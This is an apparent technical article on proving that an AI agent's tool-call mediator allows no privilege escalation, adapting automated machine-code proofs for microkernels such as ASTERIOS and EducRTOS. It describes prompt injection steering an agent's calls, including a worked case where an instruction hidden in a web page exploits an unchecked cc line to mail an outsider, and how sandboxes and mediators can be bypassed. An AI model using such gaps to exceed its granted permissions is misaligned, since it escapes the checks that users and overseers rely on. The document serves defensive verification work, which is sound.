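# Proving that an AI agent's mediation layer allows no privilege escalation, by automated verification of its executable code

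## Agent tool calls, the layer that checks them, and what a proof about code means

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that acts on what the model writes. The model produces only text. That text can include a tool call, which is a request for an action such as reading a file or sending an email. Ordinary code extracts the request and carries it out. The whole program around the model is the agent runtime, and the part of it that decides which calls go ahead is the mediation layer, or mediator.

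Agents need a mediator because no one can guarantee that the model will choose safe calls. Models make mistakes, and attackers can steer their calls by hiding instructions in the web pages and messages from strangers that they read, which is called prompt injection. A bug in the mediator can then let an attacker do anything the agent's accounts are allowed to do.

Operating systems have had a version of this problem for more than fifty years. A kernel, the core program of an operating system, has to run other people's programs without letting them take over the machine. For some small kernels, researchers can now prove automatically, from the machine code, that no program can take over the machine. An agent's mediator does a similar job under different conditions.

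### One email, step by step

Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) illustrate *Agenra*, a policy language for agents, with a small office task. The agent must take a private report, pick out the public fields, look up Alice's address in a directory, and send her the result once.

The model begins by writing a call to the mail tool, usually as an object in JSON, a standard text format for structured data (*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, 2026). The runtime then parses the call. *Metis* (Yu, 2026) describes an agent runtime in which a parsed call has an identifier, a tool name and a structured input, which here would hold the recipient and the body. Some model providers send a call whole, while others send its arguments in fragments that the parser has to assemble before any check can start.

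Next the mediator compares the call with the policy, the written rules for which calls, arguments, recipients and quantities are acceptable. Yu's gate allows the call, denies it, or pauses to ask a person. For the email to Alice, the mediator of Shivakumar and colleagues checks the confidentiality label on the body, the tool that produced the body, the recipient's address, and the number of sends left. The model gives the name of a stored value instead of the body itself, and the software fetches and checks that value, so the model cannot submit the private report while calling it the public summary.

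If the call passes, the mediator marks the one permitted send as used before it starts the mail tool. A failed attempt also uses up the send, because it may be unclear whether the message left. The runtime then returns the tool's result to the model, which reads it and generates its next piece of text. In Yu's runtime, a denied call also returns a result, an error message with the call's identifier, and the model can continue.

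The same policy gives different answers to calls that look much alike:

| Call that the agent proposes | What settles it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Public summary to Alice's directory address | Label, origin, recipient and remaining sends all fit | Allow |
| Raw report to Alice | Confidentiality label | Reject |
| Second send, even as a retry after a failure | No sends left | Reject |
| Public text from some other tool, to Alice | Origin of the body | Reject |

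The second send shows why a mediator needs memory. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes the general cycle. Let s be the current state, which includes everything the policy depends on, and t the proposed call. Before the tool runs, the mediator computes the state that would follow, s′ = Δ(s, t). If the policy blocks s′, the mediator discards it and keeps s. Otherwise the tool runs and s′ becomes the current state.

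An email call is easy to check because it names its recipient. A shell command is harder, because one line can start a script that reads files and opens network connections. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes software that runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and records its requests to the operating system. The software keeps the changes only if the policy allows what the command did. In the paper's example, an agent uploads a status report, copies a sensitive inventory over it, and issues the same upload command again. The software accepts the first upload but rejects the second because the file now contains the inventory.

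### Policy, mediator and sandbox

A sandbox often sits beneath the mediator. Here the word has its computer security meaning of a mechanism that restricts what an untrusted program may reach. AI researchers also use it for simulators and supervised trials, as Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) point out in *AI Sandboxes*. *SideKernel* (2026) sorts sandboxes by where the boundary lies. Some, such as Linux containers, rely on controls inside the operating system that the agent shares with everything else. Others put the agent in a virtual machine with its own kernel. The same paper reports that most users of AI coding agents run no sandbox.

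A sandbox and a mediator catch different things. A sandbox rule that allows a connection to the mail server allows it for every recipient and any number of messages, so it can't limit the agent to one email to Alice. A mediator can enforce that limit, but only on calls that reach it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) warns that a sandbox no longer protects completely if the agent can reach a helper tool outside it or an unfiltered channel. Sandboxes also have bugs. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) recommends using both layers and cites Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that allowed privilege escalation and was present for nearly a decade.

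A proof about a program treats code and configuration differently, so it helps to sort the parts:

- The mediator is code: the parser, the policy check, and the dispatcher that starts the tools.
- The policy is configuration. "Send to Alice's directory address, once" is a policy entry, and an administrator can change it without touching the mediator.
- Each tool is code, but the declaration of what the tool does (this one sends mail, that one deletes files) is configuration, and the mediator relies on it.
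- The sandbox is some of each. The isolation mechanism is code in the kernel or the virtual-machine software, while the list of files and network addresses that the agent may use is configuration.

A policy can be hard to separate from the code that enforces it. Sistla and colleagues write their policies as programs in Lean 4, a language for both programming and machine-checked proof. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) compiles the fixed part of a sandbox policy into rules that the Linux kernel enforces, and a small supervisor program makes the decisions that depend on what happens at run time.

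Correct code does not make up for a poor policy. When Shivakumar and colleagues left out the rule about the origin of the message body, their mediator enforced the policy as written and let unrelated public text go to Alice.

### Three requirements from 1972

The idea of a small checking component comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force, which needed people with different security clearances to share one computer. The study assumes that a malicious user may have a legitimate account and be free to write and run programs. It proposes a reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do.

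The study set three requirements for any mechanism that implements a reference monitor:

- It must be tamper-proof. If an attacker can alter the checks, they are worth nothing.
- The system must always invoke it. Any program that can skip the checks becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standard.
- It must be small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness somebody can assure.

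Anderson then compared GCOS III, a commercial system of the time, with this list. The system's hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off, even while doing work for a user, so the checks were not always in force. If the whole operating system were counted as the reference monitor, the monitor would have 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse.

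All three requirements carry over to agents. "Always invoked" becomes what security engineers call complete mediation, which means the agent cannot affect the outside world without going through the mediator. Tamper-proofing is difficult when the agent and the mediator run in one process. Shivakumar and colleagues forbid the agent to change the policy, but they enforce this inside a Python program and state that their barrier does not isolate arbitrary Python code. If the agent can run its own code in that process, something else has to protect the mediator.

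### How a kernel confines programs

A kernel gets this protection from the processor. Processors have two or more levels of privilege, traditionally drawn as concentric protection rings. Code in the innermost ring, ring 0, can execute every instruction and reach all of memory. Ordinary programs run in an outer ring, where the hardware blocks certain instructions and any access to memory outside a permitted range. When a program needs more than this allows, such as a file from the disk, it makes a system call, which switches the processor to the privileged level and jumps to an entry point that the kernel set in advance.

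Nicole, Lemerre and colleagues (2020), in *No Crash, No Exploit*, explain the mechanism with a toy kernel. One bit in a processor register records whether the running code is privileged. Two further registers hold the memory segments that unprivileged code may touch, and only privileged code can change them. When a timer interrupts a program, the kernel

1. saves the program's registers,
2. picks the next program to run,
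3. loads that program's memory segments into the two protection registers,
4. restores its saved registers, with the privilege bit off, and hands over the processor.

Confinement depends on the last two steps. If the kernel restores a register value with the privilege bit on, or loads a segment that overlaps its own memory, the next program can take over the machine. For a kernel, this is privilege escalation, because the processor is in a privileged state that the kernel does not control.

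Agent runtimes have no such bit for tool calls. The processor executes much the same instructions for an email to Alice as for an email to an attacker, and both may be legal for an ordinary program. The two are distinguished only by a policy, which people write and may change.

### What a proof about code covers

Programmers write source code in a language such as C, and a compiler and a linker turn it into an executable, the file of machine instructions that the processor runs. A proof about the source does not show that the executable matches it, and compilers and linkers have bugs. The gap is wider for kernels. *Automatically Proving Microkernels Free from Privilege Escalation from their Executable* (2020) points to their many error-prone interactions with the hardware, which the rules of the source language do not describe. Nicole and colleagues once found a bit in a kernel file that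 had flipped when somebody copied the file, an error that nobody could have found by reading the source.

Testing checks a program's behavior on chosen inputs, while a proof covers all inputs and every order of events, within its stated assumptions. Anderson's panel knew of several expert teams that had tried to break into computers of the time, and all had succeeded. The panel argued that even if a team failed, the only conclusion would be that "the security state of the system is unknown".

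We can use Alice's email to show what a proof looks like. Suppose the mediator stores a number, *left*, which starts at 1. For every proposed send, its code checks whether *left* is above zero. If so, it subtracts one from *left* and calls the mail tool; otherwise, it rejects the send. Let *tried* count the calls to the mail tool. We want to prove that *tried* never exceeds 1, whatever the model proposes.

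An invariant is a statement that is true at the start and stays true after each step. One example is "*tried* plus *left* equals 1, and *left* is not negative". It is true at the start, when *tried* is 0 and *left* is 1. A permitted send raises *tried* by one and lowers *left* by one, so the sum stays the same, and the test keeps *left* from going below zero. A rejected send changes nothing. The statement therefore holds after every step of every run, which implies that *tried* is at most 1.

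The claim "*tried* is at most 1" is too weak for this argument because it allows a state in which *tried* and *left* are both 1, and one more send from that state would make the claim false. Finding the stronger statement is usually the hard part. In the hand-made proof of seL4, a well-known verified kernel, stating and proving invariants took 80% of the effort, according to Nicole and colleagues. The argument also assumes that the mediator handles one call at a time, as the proofs of Shivakumar and colleagues do. Otherwise, the mediator could check two simultaneous calls while *left* is still 1 and allow both.

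Abstract interpretation finds invariants automatically. The analyser starts with the set of the program's initial states, adds the states that the code can produce from them, and repeats until nothing new appears. To finish in reasonable time, it approximates, so the final set may include states that the program can't reach. The analysis is sound if the set includes every state that the program can reach. Any property that holds for every state in the set is then an invariant of the program.

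Rounding outwards can cause false alarms. Suppose the analyser keeps a separate range for each number. It finds that *left* lies between 0 and 1, but it doesn't track how *left* relates to *tried*. It must then allow for a state in which one send has happened and *left* is still 1, which permits another send, and so on without limit. The analyser cannot prove the property at this point, so it raises an alarm. The code is correct, so the alarm is false, and an analyser that also tracked the sum of the two numbers would not raise it. The same alarm would indicate a real fault if the code subtracted from *left* only after the mail tool reported success. The connection could then time out after a message went out but before the report came back, and the agent could send a second copy.

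Every proof also depends on things it does not cover, called its trusted base. Nicole and colleagues, who work from the executable, trust the hardware, the program that loads the kernel into memory, and their own analyser. Sistla and colleagues, who prove properties of policies in Lean, trust the operating system's kernel, the software that traces each command and interprets the trace, the network proxy, and Lean's proof checker, compiler and runtime. An error in any of these could let a forbidden action through even though every theorem is true.

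### The state of affairs in late 2026

Automatic proofs from the executable exist for kernels. Nicole and colleagues used BINSEC/CODEX, a binary analyser from the French research institute CEA List, to prove an unmodified industrial kernel free from privilege escalation with 58 lines of hand-written annotations, and a much simpler kernel with none. For agents, the proofs so far are about source code. Moon and Varshney verified the dispatch loop of PocketFlow, a deliberately minimal agent framework, in the verification language Dafny, then compiled it to Python. They assume that the compiler is correct, and so is the parser that turns the model's output into typed actions. Shivakumar and colleagues proved properties of a mediator core in Lean, and likewise assume that Lean's compiler and the Python layer around the core are correct. Three searches of arXiv, the preprint server where most of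 this work appears, found no fully automated proof of an agent's mediator from its executable. The searches did not cover the wider web or the news, so a company may have done it without writing a paper.

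## How freedom from privilege escalation was proved from a kernel's executable

Nicole and colleagues give their analyser, BINSEC/CODEX, two files. One contains the kernel's machine code. The other, the user image, contains the programs that will run on the kernel and the tables that describe them. The analyser tries to compute an invariant of the whole machine from these files, without a specification of what the kernel is supposed to do. If it finds one and raises no alarms, the kernel is free from privilege escalation.

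The proof depends on a short mathematical argument about what an attacker could do with a privileged processor, and on an analyser precise enough to work on raw machine code.

### The toy kernel in memory

The toy kernel switches between two threads, which are programs that take turns on the processor. It runs on an imaginary 8-bit machine where every address holds one byte. In hexadecimal, the part of memory that matters looks like this:

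| Address | Content | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| a0 | a7 | *cur*, the address of the current thread's record |
| a1 | a8 | *ctx*, the address of that thread's saved registers |
| a2–a6 | ae c8 d5 01 a7 | First thread: address of its memory table, saved program counter, saved stack pointer, saved flags, address of the next thread |
| a7–ab | ae c8 d8 01 a2 | Second thread, in the same layout |
| ac–ad | a2 02 | Interface: where the thread records start, and how many there are |
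| ae–b1 | c0 0f e0 0f | Memory table: a code segment from c0 to cf and a data segment from e0 to ef |

The first two rows belong to the kernel and the rest to the user image. Each thread record ends with the address of the other, so the kernel alternates between the two threads. Before it hands over the processor, it loads the addresses of the two segment entries, ae and b0, into the protection registers mpu₁ and mpu₂.

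The thread records lie outside both segments, so the first thread can't turn on its own privilege bit by writing to a5, where the kernel keeps that thread's flags. *Automatically Proving Microkernels Free from Privilege Escalation from their Executable* describes a less direct attack, in which a thread overflows the kernel's stack so that the kernel jumps to the wrong instruction.

### Escalation as a reachable state

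A state of the machine is the content of every register and every byte of memory. Let S be the set of all states and S₀ the set of states in which the machine can start. We write s → s′ if one instruction or interrupt can take the machine from s to s′. The triple ⟨S, S₀, →⟩ is a transition system.

In any given state, the processor is either privileged or not, and either the kernel or the attacker is in control. The kernel is in control if the next instruction comes from the kernel's executable and nobody has modified it. In all other states the attacker is in control, because the attacker may have written any of the user programs. That leaves four combinations:

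| | Unprivileged | Privileged |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel in control | Allowed | Allowed |
| Attacker in control | Allowed | Privilege escalation |

A kernel is vulnerable if the machine can get from a starting state to the bottom right corner. In symbols, with →* for any number of steps:

∃ s₀ ∈ S₀, ∃ s ∈ S : s₀ →* s ∧ privileged(s) ∧ attacker-controlled(s)

The definition covers both an attacker who injects instructions into the kernel and a kernel that gives away its privilege by mistake. But a kernel can be free from privilege escalation and still, for example, let one task read another's data or never run some task.

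The definition is hard to use directly in practice because the relation → depends on which user programs are running, and a proof about two particular programs is of little use when the attacker chooses them.

### One transition in place of every user program

Nicole and colleagues get around this by replacing the user programs with something at least as dangerous as any of them. They define a second relation, ⇝, which they call the empowered transition. We have s ⇝ s′ if either

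- s → s′, as before, or
- the attacker controls s, and some sequence of instructions leads from s to s′.

The sequence can be anything, even one that appears in no program in the user image. But the hardware still applies its rules, so an unprivileged sequence cannot write outside the open segments or change the protection registers.

In the toy machine, one empowered transition puts arbitrary values in the thread's program counter, its stack pointer, the flag bits that unprivileged code may change, and all of c0–cf and e0–ef. If the privilege bit were on, it would put arbitrary values everywhere. To model this transition, the analyser only has to discard what it had worked out about those registers and addresses, without simulating any attacker's code. This takes 23 lines of the analyser's OCaml code for ARM processors and 62 for x86. These lines depend on the processor but not on the kernel.

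**Theorem 1.** Every state that the machine can reach by → it can also reach by ⇝.

Every → step is by definition also a ⇝ step, so if no escalation is possible with ⇝, none is possible on the real machine. The converse does not hold, since a kernel may be safe only because its particular programs never attempt an escalation. The method will not prove such a kernel safe.

### Why almost any invariant is enough

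Given one assumption about the hardware, we can prove that the bottom right corner is out of reach using a much weaker invariant than one that implies this by itself.

**Assumption 1.** By running an arbitrary sequence of privileged instructions, one can reach any state in S.

Privileged code can write to any register and any address, so this is close to a description of what privilege means.

**Theorem 2.** If privilege escalation is possible with ⇝, the only property that holds in every reachable state is the trivial one, which is true of all states.

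**Theorem 3.** If any non-trivial invariant holds with ⇝, then privilege escalation is impossible.

Suppose the attacker can reach a privileged state in the toy kernel. The empowered transition from that state includes every sequence of privileged instructions, and one of those sequences writes 05 to address a0, so the claim "address a0 never holds the value 05" is false. Any other claim that rules out even one state is also false, because the attacker can reach that state. This is Theorem 2. Theorem 3 is its contrapositive, so if the claim about a0 is true, the attacker cannot reach a privileged state.

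A fact about one byte therefore proves that the kernel protects itself. The proof doesn't depend on threads, schedulers or anything else that the toy kernel does, so nobody has to write a specification. Nicole and colleagues call such a property implicit. A more familiar implicit property is the absence of run-time errors. Their conference slides analyse a loop that counts *i* down from 100 while it exceeds 1, after which the program divides 42 by *i*. An analyser that keeps a range for each variable finds that *i* is exactly 1 after the loop, which proves the division safe without a specification of the program.

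Theorem 2 also implies that any other statement about a kernel's behavior depends on the assumption that the kernel is free from privilege escalation, until someone has shown that it is.

For Assumption 1 to hold, S must exclude states that no software could produce. *Automated Verification of Systems Code using Type-Based Memory Abstractions* (Nicole, 2022) points out that some registers can hold only certain values, and that software may be unable to change some memory locations that belong to devices. If S contained an impossible state, "the machine is not in that state" would count as a non-trivial invariant, and Theorem 3 would imply that every kernel is free of privilege escalation, even kernels that allow it.

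The shortcut also relies on privilege being all or nothing. An attacker who gains privilege on a processor gains control of everything, so showing that one fact survives is enough to rule out escalation. But an agent can get a forbidden email past its mediator without gaining control of the mediator. Most true statements about the mediator would stay true, so proving one of them would not rule out the email.

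### Recovering the program and its values together

The remaining job is to find a non-trivial invariant automatically, which is difficult for machine code. Memory is one long array of bytes with no types. Worse, the executable doesn't list which instruction can follow which. When a function returns, the processor jumps to whatever address is on the stack, so working out where the program goes requires knowing the values in memory, which themselves depend on where the program has been.

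BINSEC/CODEX builds up both at once:

1. It starts with a graph that contains only the kernel's first instruction. The initial memory comes from the executable, and the registers indicate that the machine has just been reset.
2. It propagates values through the graph as it stands. For each instruction, this gives a superset of the values that every tracked register and address can hold at that point.
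3. It uses those values to work out where each instruction can lead, and adds any new connections to the graph.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until no new connection appears.

Eventually the graph reaches a jump that leaves the kernel's code. According to Nicole, if the processor might still be privileged at that point, the analyser reports a possible escalation and stops. Otherwise it applies the empowered transition and continues from the kernel's entry point, as if an interrupt had arrived. It therefore analyses the whole cycle from kernel to user program and back without examining any user program's code.

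For the toy kernel, we can follow the two variables *cur* and *ctx* around the cycle, starting from the memory shown earlier:

| Point in the cycle | *cur* | *ctx* |
|---|---|---|
| First entry to the kernel | a7 | a8 |
| After choosing the next thread | a2 | a3 |
| Second entry, combined with the first | a2 or a7 | a3 or a8 |
| After choosing the next thread | a2 or a7 | a3 or a8 |

Another trip around adds nothing, so the analysis stops. The invariant it has found includes these facts:

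- *cur* and the "next thread" byte of each record hold a2 or a7.
- mpu₁ always holds ae, and mpu₂ always holds b0.
- The privilege bit is off in both saved copies of the flags and in the register from which the kernel restores them.
- The two open segments, the saved program counters and the saved stack pointers can hold anything.
- The memory table never changes.

Any one of the restrictions would be enough for Theorem 3. We can also see directly that the kernel is safe, because every thread starts unprivileged, with only its own two segments open.

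Real kernels need a more precise analysis than this example suggests. The analyser tracks the range of each value as both a signed and an unsigned number. It also tracks remainders, such as whether a value is a multiple of 4. It analyses a function separately for each place that calls it, and unrolls loops when it can bound the number of repetitions. This precision is practical because microkernels are small and avoid recursion.

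### From one memory layout to all of them

The analysis just described, called in-context, needs no annotations, but it does need the exact layout of the user image, and a small imprecision can make the proof fail. Suppose the analyser had approximated "*cur* is a2 or a7" as "*cur* is somewhere from a2 to a7". It would then have to allow for *cur* being a3. The kernel reads the address of a thread's memory table from the first byte of the thread's record. At a3 that byte is the first thread's saved program counter, which the thread can set to anything. The analyser would therefore have to assume that the protection registers might point anywhere and that the thread might be able to write anywhere, which leaves only the trivial invariant.

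Nicole and colleagues also found that the in-context analysis's running time grows with the square of the number of tasks. With 1,000 tasks, it may have to list 1,000 possible addresses for one pointer. A company that sells a kernel without its source code wants to verify it once, before its customers have written any tasks.

For these reasons they also developed a parameterized analysis, which describes the user image by types in place of addresses. A type here is much like a type in C, with optional conditions. For the toy kernel, the conditions say that

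- saved flags have the privilege bit off,
- a segment open to a thread starts above the last address of the kernel,
- the number of threads in the interface is the true length of the thread array, and is at least one.

The analyser no longer tracks what the thread records contain. It checks that each value the kernel writes to one fits the type at that address. The invariant for *cur* becomes "the address of a thread record". The same invariant covers a2 and a7 in the image above and 1,000 addresses in an image with 1,000 threads, and the analyser never lists them.

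Machine code needs an unusual type system for this because a pointer to a record and a pointer to the record's first field, which have different types in C, are the same number in machine code. The analyser therefore gives one address several types at once. For example, a5 is the address of the fourth byte of a thread record, the third byte of a saved context, and a set of flags. Two addresses whose types are not related in this way cannot be the same address, so the analyser can conclude that a write to a thread record does not change the memory tables.

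The proof assumes that the user image fits the declared types. A separate program checks this for each image by starting at the interface, following every pointer, and comparing what it finds with the declared types and conditions. A person has to specify which images are acceptable, because the toy kernel is unsafe with a bad image, such as one whose list of threads points into the kernel's own code.

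### Boot code

Types work well for code that keeps tables in order, but much less well for code that sets them up. When a kernel boots, it may have to link the threads into a list or build the memory tables from scratch, and until it has finished, the memory doesn't fit the types. Nicole and colleagues therefore treat boot code separately:

1. They run the typed analysis on the boot code as if the tables were already in order, and ignore any alarms. This yields a description, so far only a guess, of the machine at the end of booting.
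2. They run the typed analysis on the rest of the kernel, starting from that description. Here alarms count.
3. They analyse the boot code again, this time in context, with the real user image. They then check that every state in which booting can end fits the description from the first step.

Ignoring alarms does not undermine the security proof, because an ignored alarm can only make the guess wrong, and the third step would detect that.

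The in-context analysis is fragile in general, but it suits boot code because almost everything in that code is determined once the user image is fixed. *Automatically Proving Microkernels Free from Privilege Escalation from their Executable* reports that 111,447 of the 111,491 instructions an industrial kernel executed during booting had only one possible outcome. The other 44 read values from hardware devices.

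### ASTERIOS

The industrial kernel is ASTERIOS, which the small company KRONO-SAFE makes and sells for use in cars, aircraft, factories and defense. The version that Nicole and colleagues analysed was a demanding test because it runs on a four-core ARM processor, has a real-time scheduler that moves tasks between cores, and protects memory with page tables that it builds while booting. Its executable has 329 functions and about 10,000 instructions.

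KRONO-SAFE's engineers were not specialists in formal methods and had not written the kernel with a proof in mind. The researchers who did the proof received the executable and one sample user image, and never saw the source code. According to Nicole, working from the executable also suited KRONO-SAFE because for some processors the company had to use the chip vendor's unverified build tools.

With four cores, two may use the same memory at the same time. The analysis first covered the boot code once for each core to find the addresses that more than one core used. A second run allowed each of those addresses to hold any value that any core might have written, and found no further shared addresses.

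Most of the type descriptions came from the sample user image, whose debugging information yielded 1,057 lines automatically. The authors then added conditions by hand. *Supplementary data* (2021), published with the paper, lists how the number of alarms on the final version of the kernel, v1, fell as they did so:

| Lines written by hand | Alarms in boot code | Alarms in the rest of the kernel |
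|---|---|---|
| 0 | Analysis fails | Analysis fails |
| 10 | 85 | 13 |
| 57 | 60 | 1 |
| 58 | 59 | 0 |
| 62 | 43 | 0 |

The first 10 lines mostly limit array indices. The next 47 specify, among other things, which pointers may be null and where the kernel can find the length of each array. The 58th specifies that all the tasks in a user image have stacks of the same size. With this line, the analysis took 406 seconds on a laptop and raised no alarms outside the boot code. Checking the sample user image also dealt with the boot code and took another 30 seconds. This completed the proof that v1, with that image, is free from privilege escalation and run-time errors.

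The 58th line narrows the result slightly, to images with equal stacks. These are the default for ASTERIOS applications, and the sample image has them. For an image with unequal stacks, one alarm remains. The paper attributes it to imprecision in the analyser, but this is a human judgement rather than a proof.

An analysis of an earlier beta version had also raised alarms, and one of them was real. A program requests a service from the kernel by making a system call with a number. The kernel rejected numbers above 7 and used the rest as an index into a table of addresses to find the code to run. But the table had only six entries, numbered 0 to 5. If a program made system call 6, the kernel read past the end of the table into some text stored after it, treated the characters as an address, and jumped there with full privilege. In some user images, an attacker could control what was at that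 address.

The analyser had no rule about system-call tables. It followed the jump to memory whose content it could not determine, so it could not decode the next instruction. The faulty routine was hand-written assembly, which source-level proofs often leave out. *Automatically Proving Microkernels Free from Privilege Escalation from their Executable* counts about 500 lines of assembly and 1,200 lines of C boot code that seL4's proof did not cover.

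The beta version also raised two false alarms. One was the alarm about stack sizes, and the other came from debugging code that wrote the hexadecimal constant deadbeef where the types required a stack address. This was harmless because the kernel always overwrote the constant before use. KRONO-SAFE had removed the debugging code and fixed the fault by v1, and both alarms disappeared.

### Ninety-six builds of EducRTOS

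The authors needed more than one kernel to test how much the method depends on details of the code, and they could not rebuild ASTERIOS without its source. So they wrote their own kernel, EducRTOS, which they also use for teaching. It runs on x86 processors and protects memory with segments, much like the toy kernel. They built it with two compilers, four optimization settings and three schedulers, with and without thread creation at run time, and with and without debug printing. This produced 96 executables of 2,346 to 2,866 instructions each.

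The analyser proved all 96 free from privilege escalation and run-time errors. The proofs used 12 to 14 lines written by hand, depending on the scheduler, and another 98 extracted automatically. Changing the compiler or the optimization level required no new lines, although it changes the machine code throughout. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to repeat a proof after each build.

Nicole and colleagues report that the analysis took between 1.6 and 73 seconds per build. The detailed list in *Supplementary data* shows that program size doesn't explain the difference. One build of 2,649 instructions took 1.6 seconds and 283 megabytes of memory. The same build with debug printing had 85 more instructions, an increase of 3%, but took 40.5 seconds, about 25 times as long, and 5.7 gigabytes. It is therefore hard to guess from a program's length how long its proof will take.

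On a simple variant, whose scheduler takes the threads in turn and which creates no threads, the in-context analysis succeeded without annotations, so this proof was fully automatic in the strictest sense. As the number of tasks increased, the running time of the in-context analysis grew quadratically, while that of the parameterized analysis, with its 12 lines of annotations, grew almost linearly. Most of the added time went to booting and checking the user image, since finding the invariant took under a second.

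### Annotations compared with an earlier method

Earlier "push-button" kernel proofs used symbolic execution, which runs a program on symbols instead of numbers, splits at each branch, and collects a formula for each path. A solver then checks whether the formulas imply the desired property. Symbolic execution is very precise, but it has to follow each path to the end, so it cannot handle a loop with no fixed limit on the number of repetitions. The BINSEC team gives the example of walking through a linked list, which most real-time schedulers have to do. Abstract interpretation can handle such loops because it merges the states from all the repetitions.

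Symbolic execution also requires people to supply the invariants, because it can only check them. Nicole and colleagues cite a proof of the small kernel CertiKOSˢ, done with the symbolic tool Serval, that needed 438 lines of specification for 1,845 instructions, or 23.7 lines per hundred. EducRTOS needed at most 0.59 lines per hundred instructions, and ASTERIOS needed 0.58.

The comparison somewhat overstates the newer method's advantage. The Serval proof established that tasks are separated from each other, a stronger property that does need a specification. The figure for ASTERIOS also depends on how instructions are counted. *Automatically Proving Microkernels Free from Privilege Escalation from their Executable*, the 2020 preprint, gives the same running times and alarms for a kernel under a pseudonym, but counts 2,542 instructions (1,746 for booting and 796 for everything after). The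 larger count for ASTERIOS includes services that run without privilege, which may explain the difference. With 2,542 instructions, 58 lines come to 2.3 per hundred.

Lines are also an imperfect measure of effort. The authors found theirs by working backwards from alarms until none remained, and they don't say how long that took. KRONO-SAFE's engineers knew what their tables contained, so they could presumably have written the lines faster. Even so, the gap is at least tenfold, and all of these figures are tiny compared with the 200,000 lines of proof for seL4.

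### Where the method stops

When the analysis is too imprecise for some piece of code, it either raises false alarms or ends with only the trivial invariant. Nicole and colleagues name several kinds of code that their tool, as of 2021, would not handle well:

- **Code that modifies itself.** The analysis relies on the kernel's instructions staying as they are in the file, and checks that nothing overwrites them.
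- **Complex lock-free code**, in which several processors update the same data without taking turns.
- **A general-purpose memory allocator**, which hands out and takes back blocks of any size, if the kernel uses it after booting. EducRTOS can create threads while running, but it takes their memory from pools of objects of one kind.
- **Fully preemptible kernels**, which an interrupt can stop in the middle of their own work. The authors expected that they could extend the analysis to these, and left it for future work.

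The 2020 preprint adds recursion to the list, and describes large kernels such as Linux and Windows as beyond the reach of any formal verification. The method also needs hardware that protects memory. Without it, an empowered attacker could immediately write to the kernel, so only trivial invariants would exist.

The memory allocator is probably the most serious of these for agent software. A Python program allocates memory in this way almost constantly.

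Even a proof with no alarms depends on the trusted base: the hardware, the bootloader and the analyser. The attacker can run any software, but the proof assumes that nobody tampers with the chip or uses a flaw in it. The compiler, the assembler, the linker and the build scripts are not part of the trusted base.

The analyser has about 41,000 lines of OCaml on top of the BINSEC platform and is many times longer than the kernels it checks. A mistake in it could lead it to approve a faulty kernel. In a test for such mistakes, the analyser refused to certify any of the versions of EducRTOS that had been deliberately given faults. Proving the analyser itself correct would shrink the trusted base further. Other researchers have built a verified analyser for C, so this is possible, but according to the paper, it would probably take a huge effort and make the tool much slower.

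## Stating what privilege escalation means for an agent runtime

Nicole and colleagues did not need a specification because a processor grants either full privilege or none. An agent, however, holds many separate permissions, so a fault can give away one of them without affecting the rest.

### A fault that leaves the invariant true

Suppose a policy lets an agent read the files in its workspace, send mail to the addresses on an allowlist, and take at most 50 steps. The mediator counts the steps and refuses every call after the fiftieth. It passes a message to the mail tool only if the "to" address is on the allowlist. But the programmer forgot to check the "cc" line, so the agent can send mail to an address outside the allowlist by putting it there.

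An attacker hides an instruction in a web page, and the model writes a message to Alice with a copy to Mallory, who is not on the list:

| | Before the call | After the call |
|---|---|---|
| Steps taken | 7 | 8 |
| Allowlist | Alice, Bob | Alice, Bob |
| People who have received mail | None | Alice, Mallory |

The agent can mail anyone in the world, but the statement "the agent has taken at most 50 steps" stays true whatever the model writes next. This is a non-trivial invariant, since it rules out every state with 51 steps, and an analyser could find it without annotations. By the reasoning that works for kernels, it would prove the mediator safe, even though it doesn't limit whom the agent can mail.

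The reasoning fails because Assumption 1 says that an attacker who has escalated can reach every state, and this attacker can't reach a state with 51 steps or one with a longer allowlist. Most true statements about the mediator remain true after the escalation, so proving any one of them is very little evidence that no escalation is possible. The escalation does violate the statement "everyone who has received mail is on the allowlist", but that statement is the policy itself, and no analyser can check it until somebody has written it down.

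Real agents have partial permissions too. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) lists 599 outcomes that matter for security, such as deleting a file outside the workspace or reading a file of credentials, and determines who can bring about each one in 13 configurations of three coding agents. In the mode of OpenAI's Codex (unrelated to BINSEC/CODEX) that asks the user for approval, the assistant can bring about 318 of the outcomes alone and another 279 with the user's consent, but cannot bring about the remaining two. Of the 13 configurations, only the "Full Access" mode of Codex resembles a privileged processor, because the assistant can bring about all 599 outcomes by itself.

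### Other uses of the term

Researchers use "privilege escalation" for several kinds of agent failure, and not all of them are properties of a mediator's code.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) counts any action outside the minimal set needed to fulfil the user's intent as privilege escalation. This is a sensible ideal, but no program contains that minimal set. By this definition, an agent escalates if it opens one unnecessary file in its own workspace. The paper also assumes that agents escalate only when hostile input prompts them to, which leaves out escalation caused by the model's own mistakes.

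Runtimes rank the text a model reads by origin, with the system's instructions above the user's and the user's above tool output. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) uses the term "instruction privilege escalation" for cases where the runtime later presents text at a higher level than its origin warrants, such as when a tool's output reappears as if the user had written it. This is a fault in the code that builds prompts, and it can occur without any effect on the outside world. If the mediator is correct for every possible model output, such a fault can change which calls the model proposes but not which calls the policy permits.

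The "untrusted-model property" in *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) comes closest to what a proof can deliver. It requires that an agent cannot exceed the authority explicitly delegated to it, even if an attacker completely controls its output. It also requires an audit trail, and that a stolen credential be useless elsewhere. To prove this property, we have to define what the attacker can do and what counts as exceeding authority. It also helps to treat an attacker who gets inside the mediator separately from one who gets a forbidden call past it.

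### What the attacker can do between calls

In the kernel proof, the empowered transition represents everything a user program might do before the kernel next runs, and it depends only on the processor.

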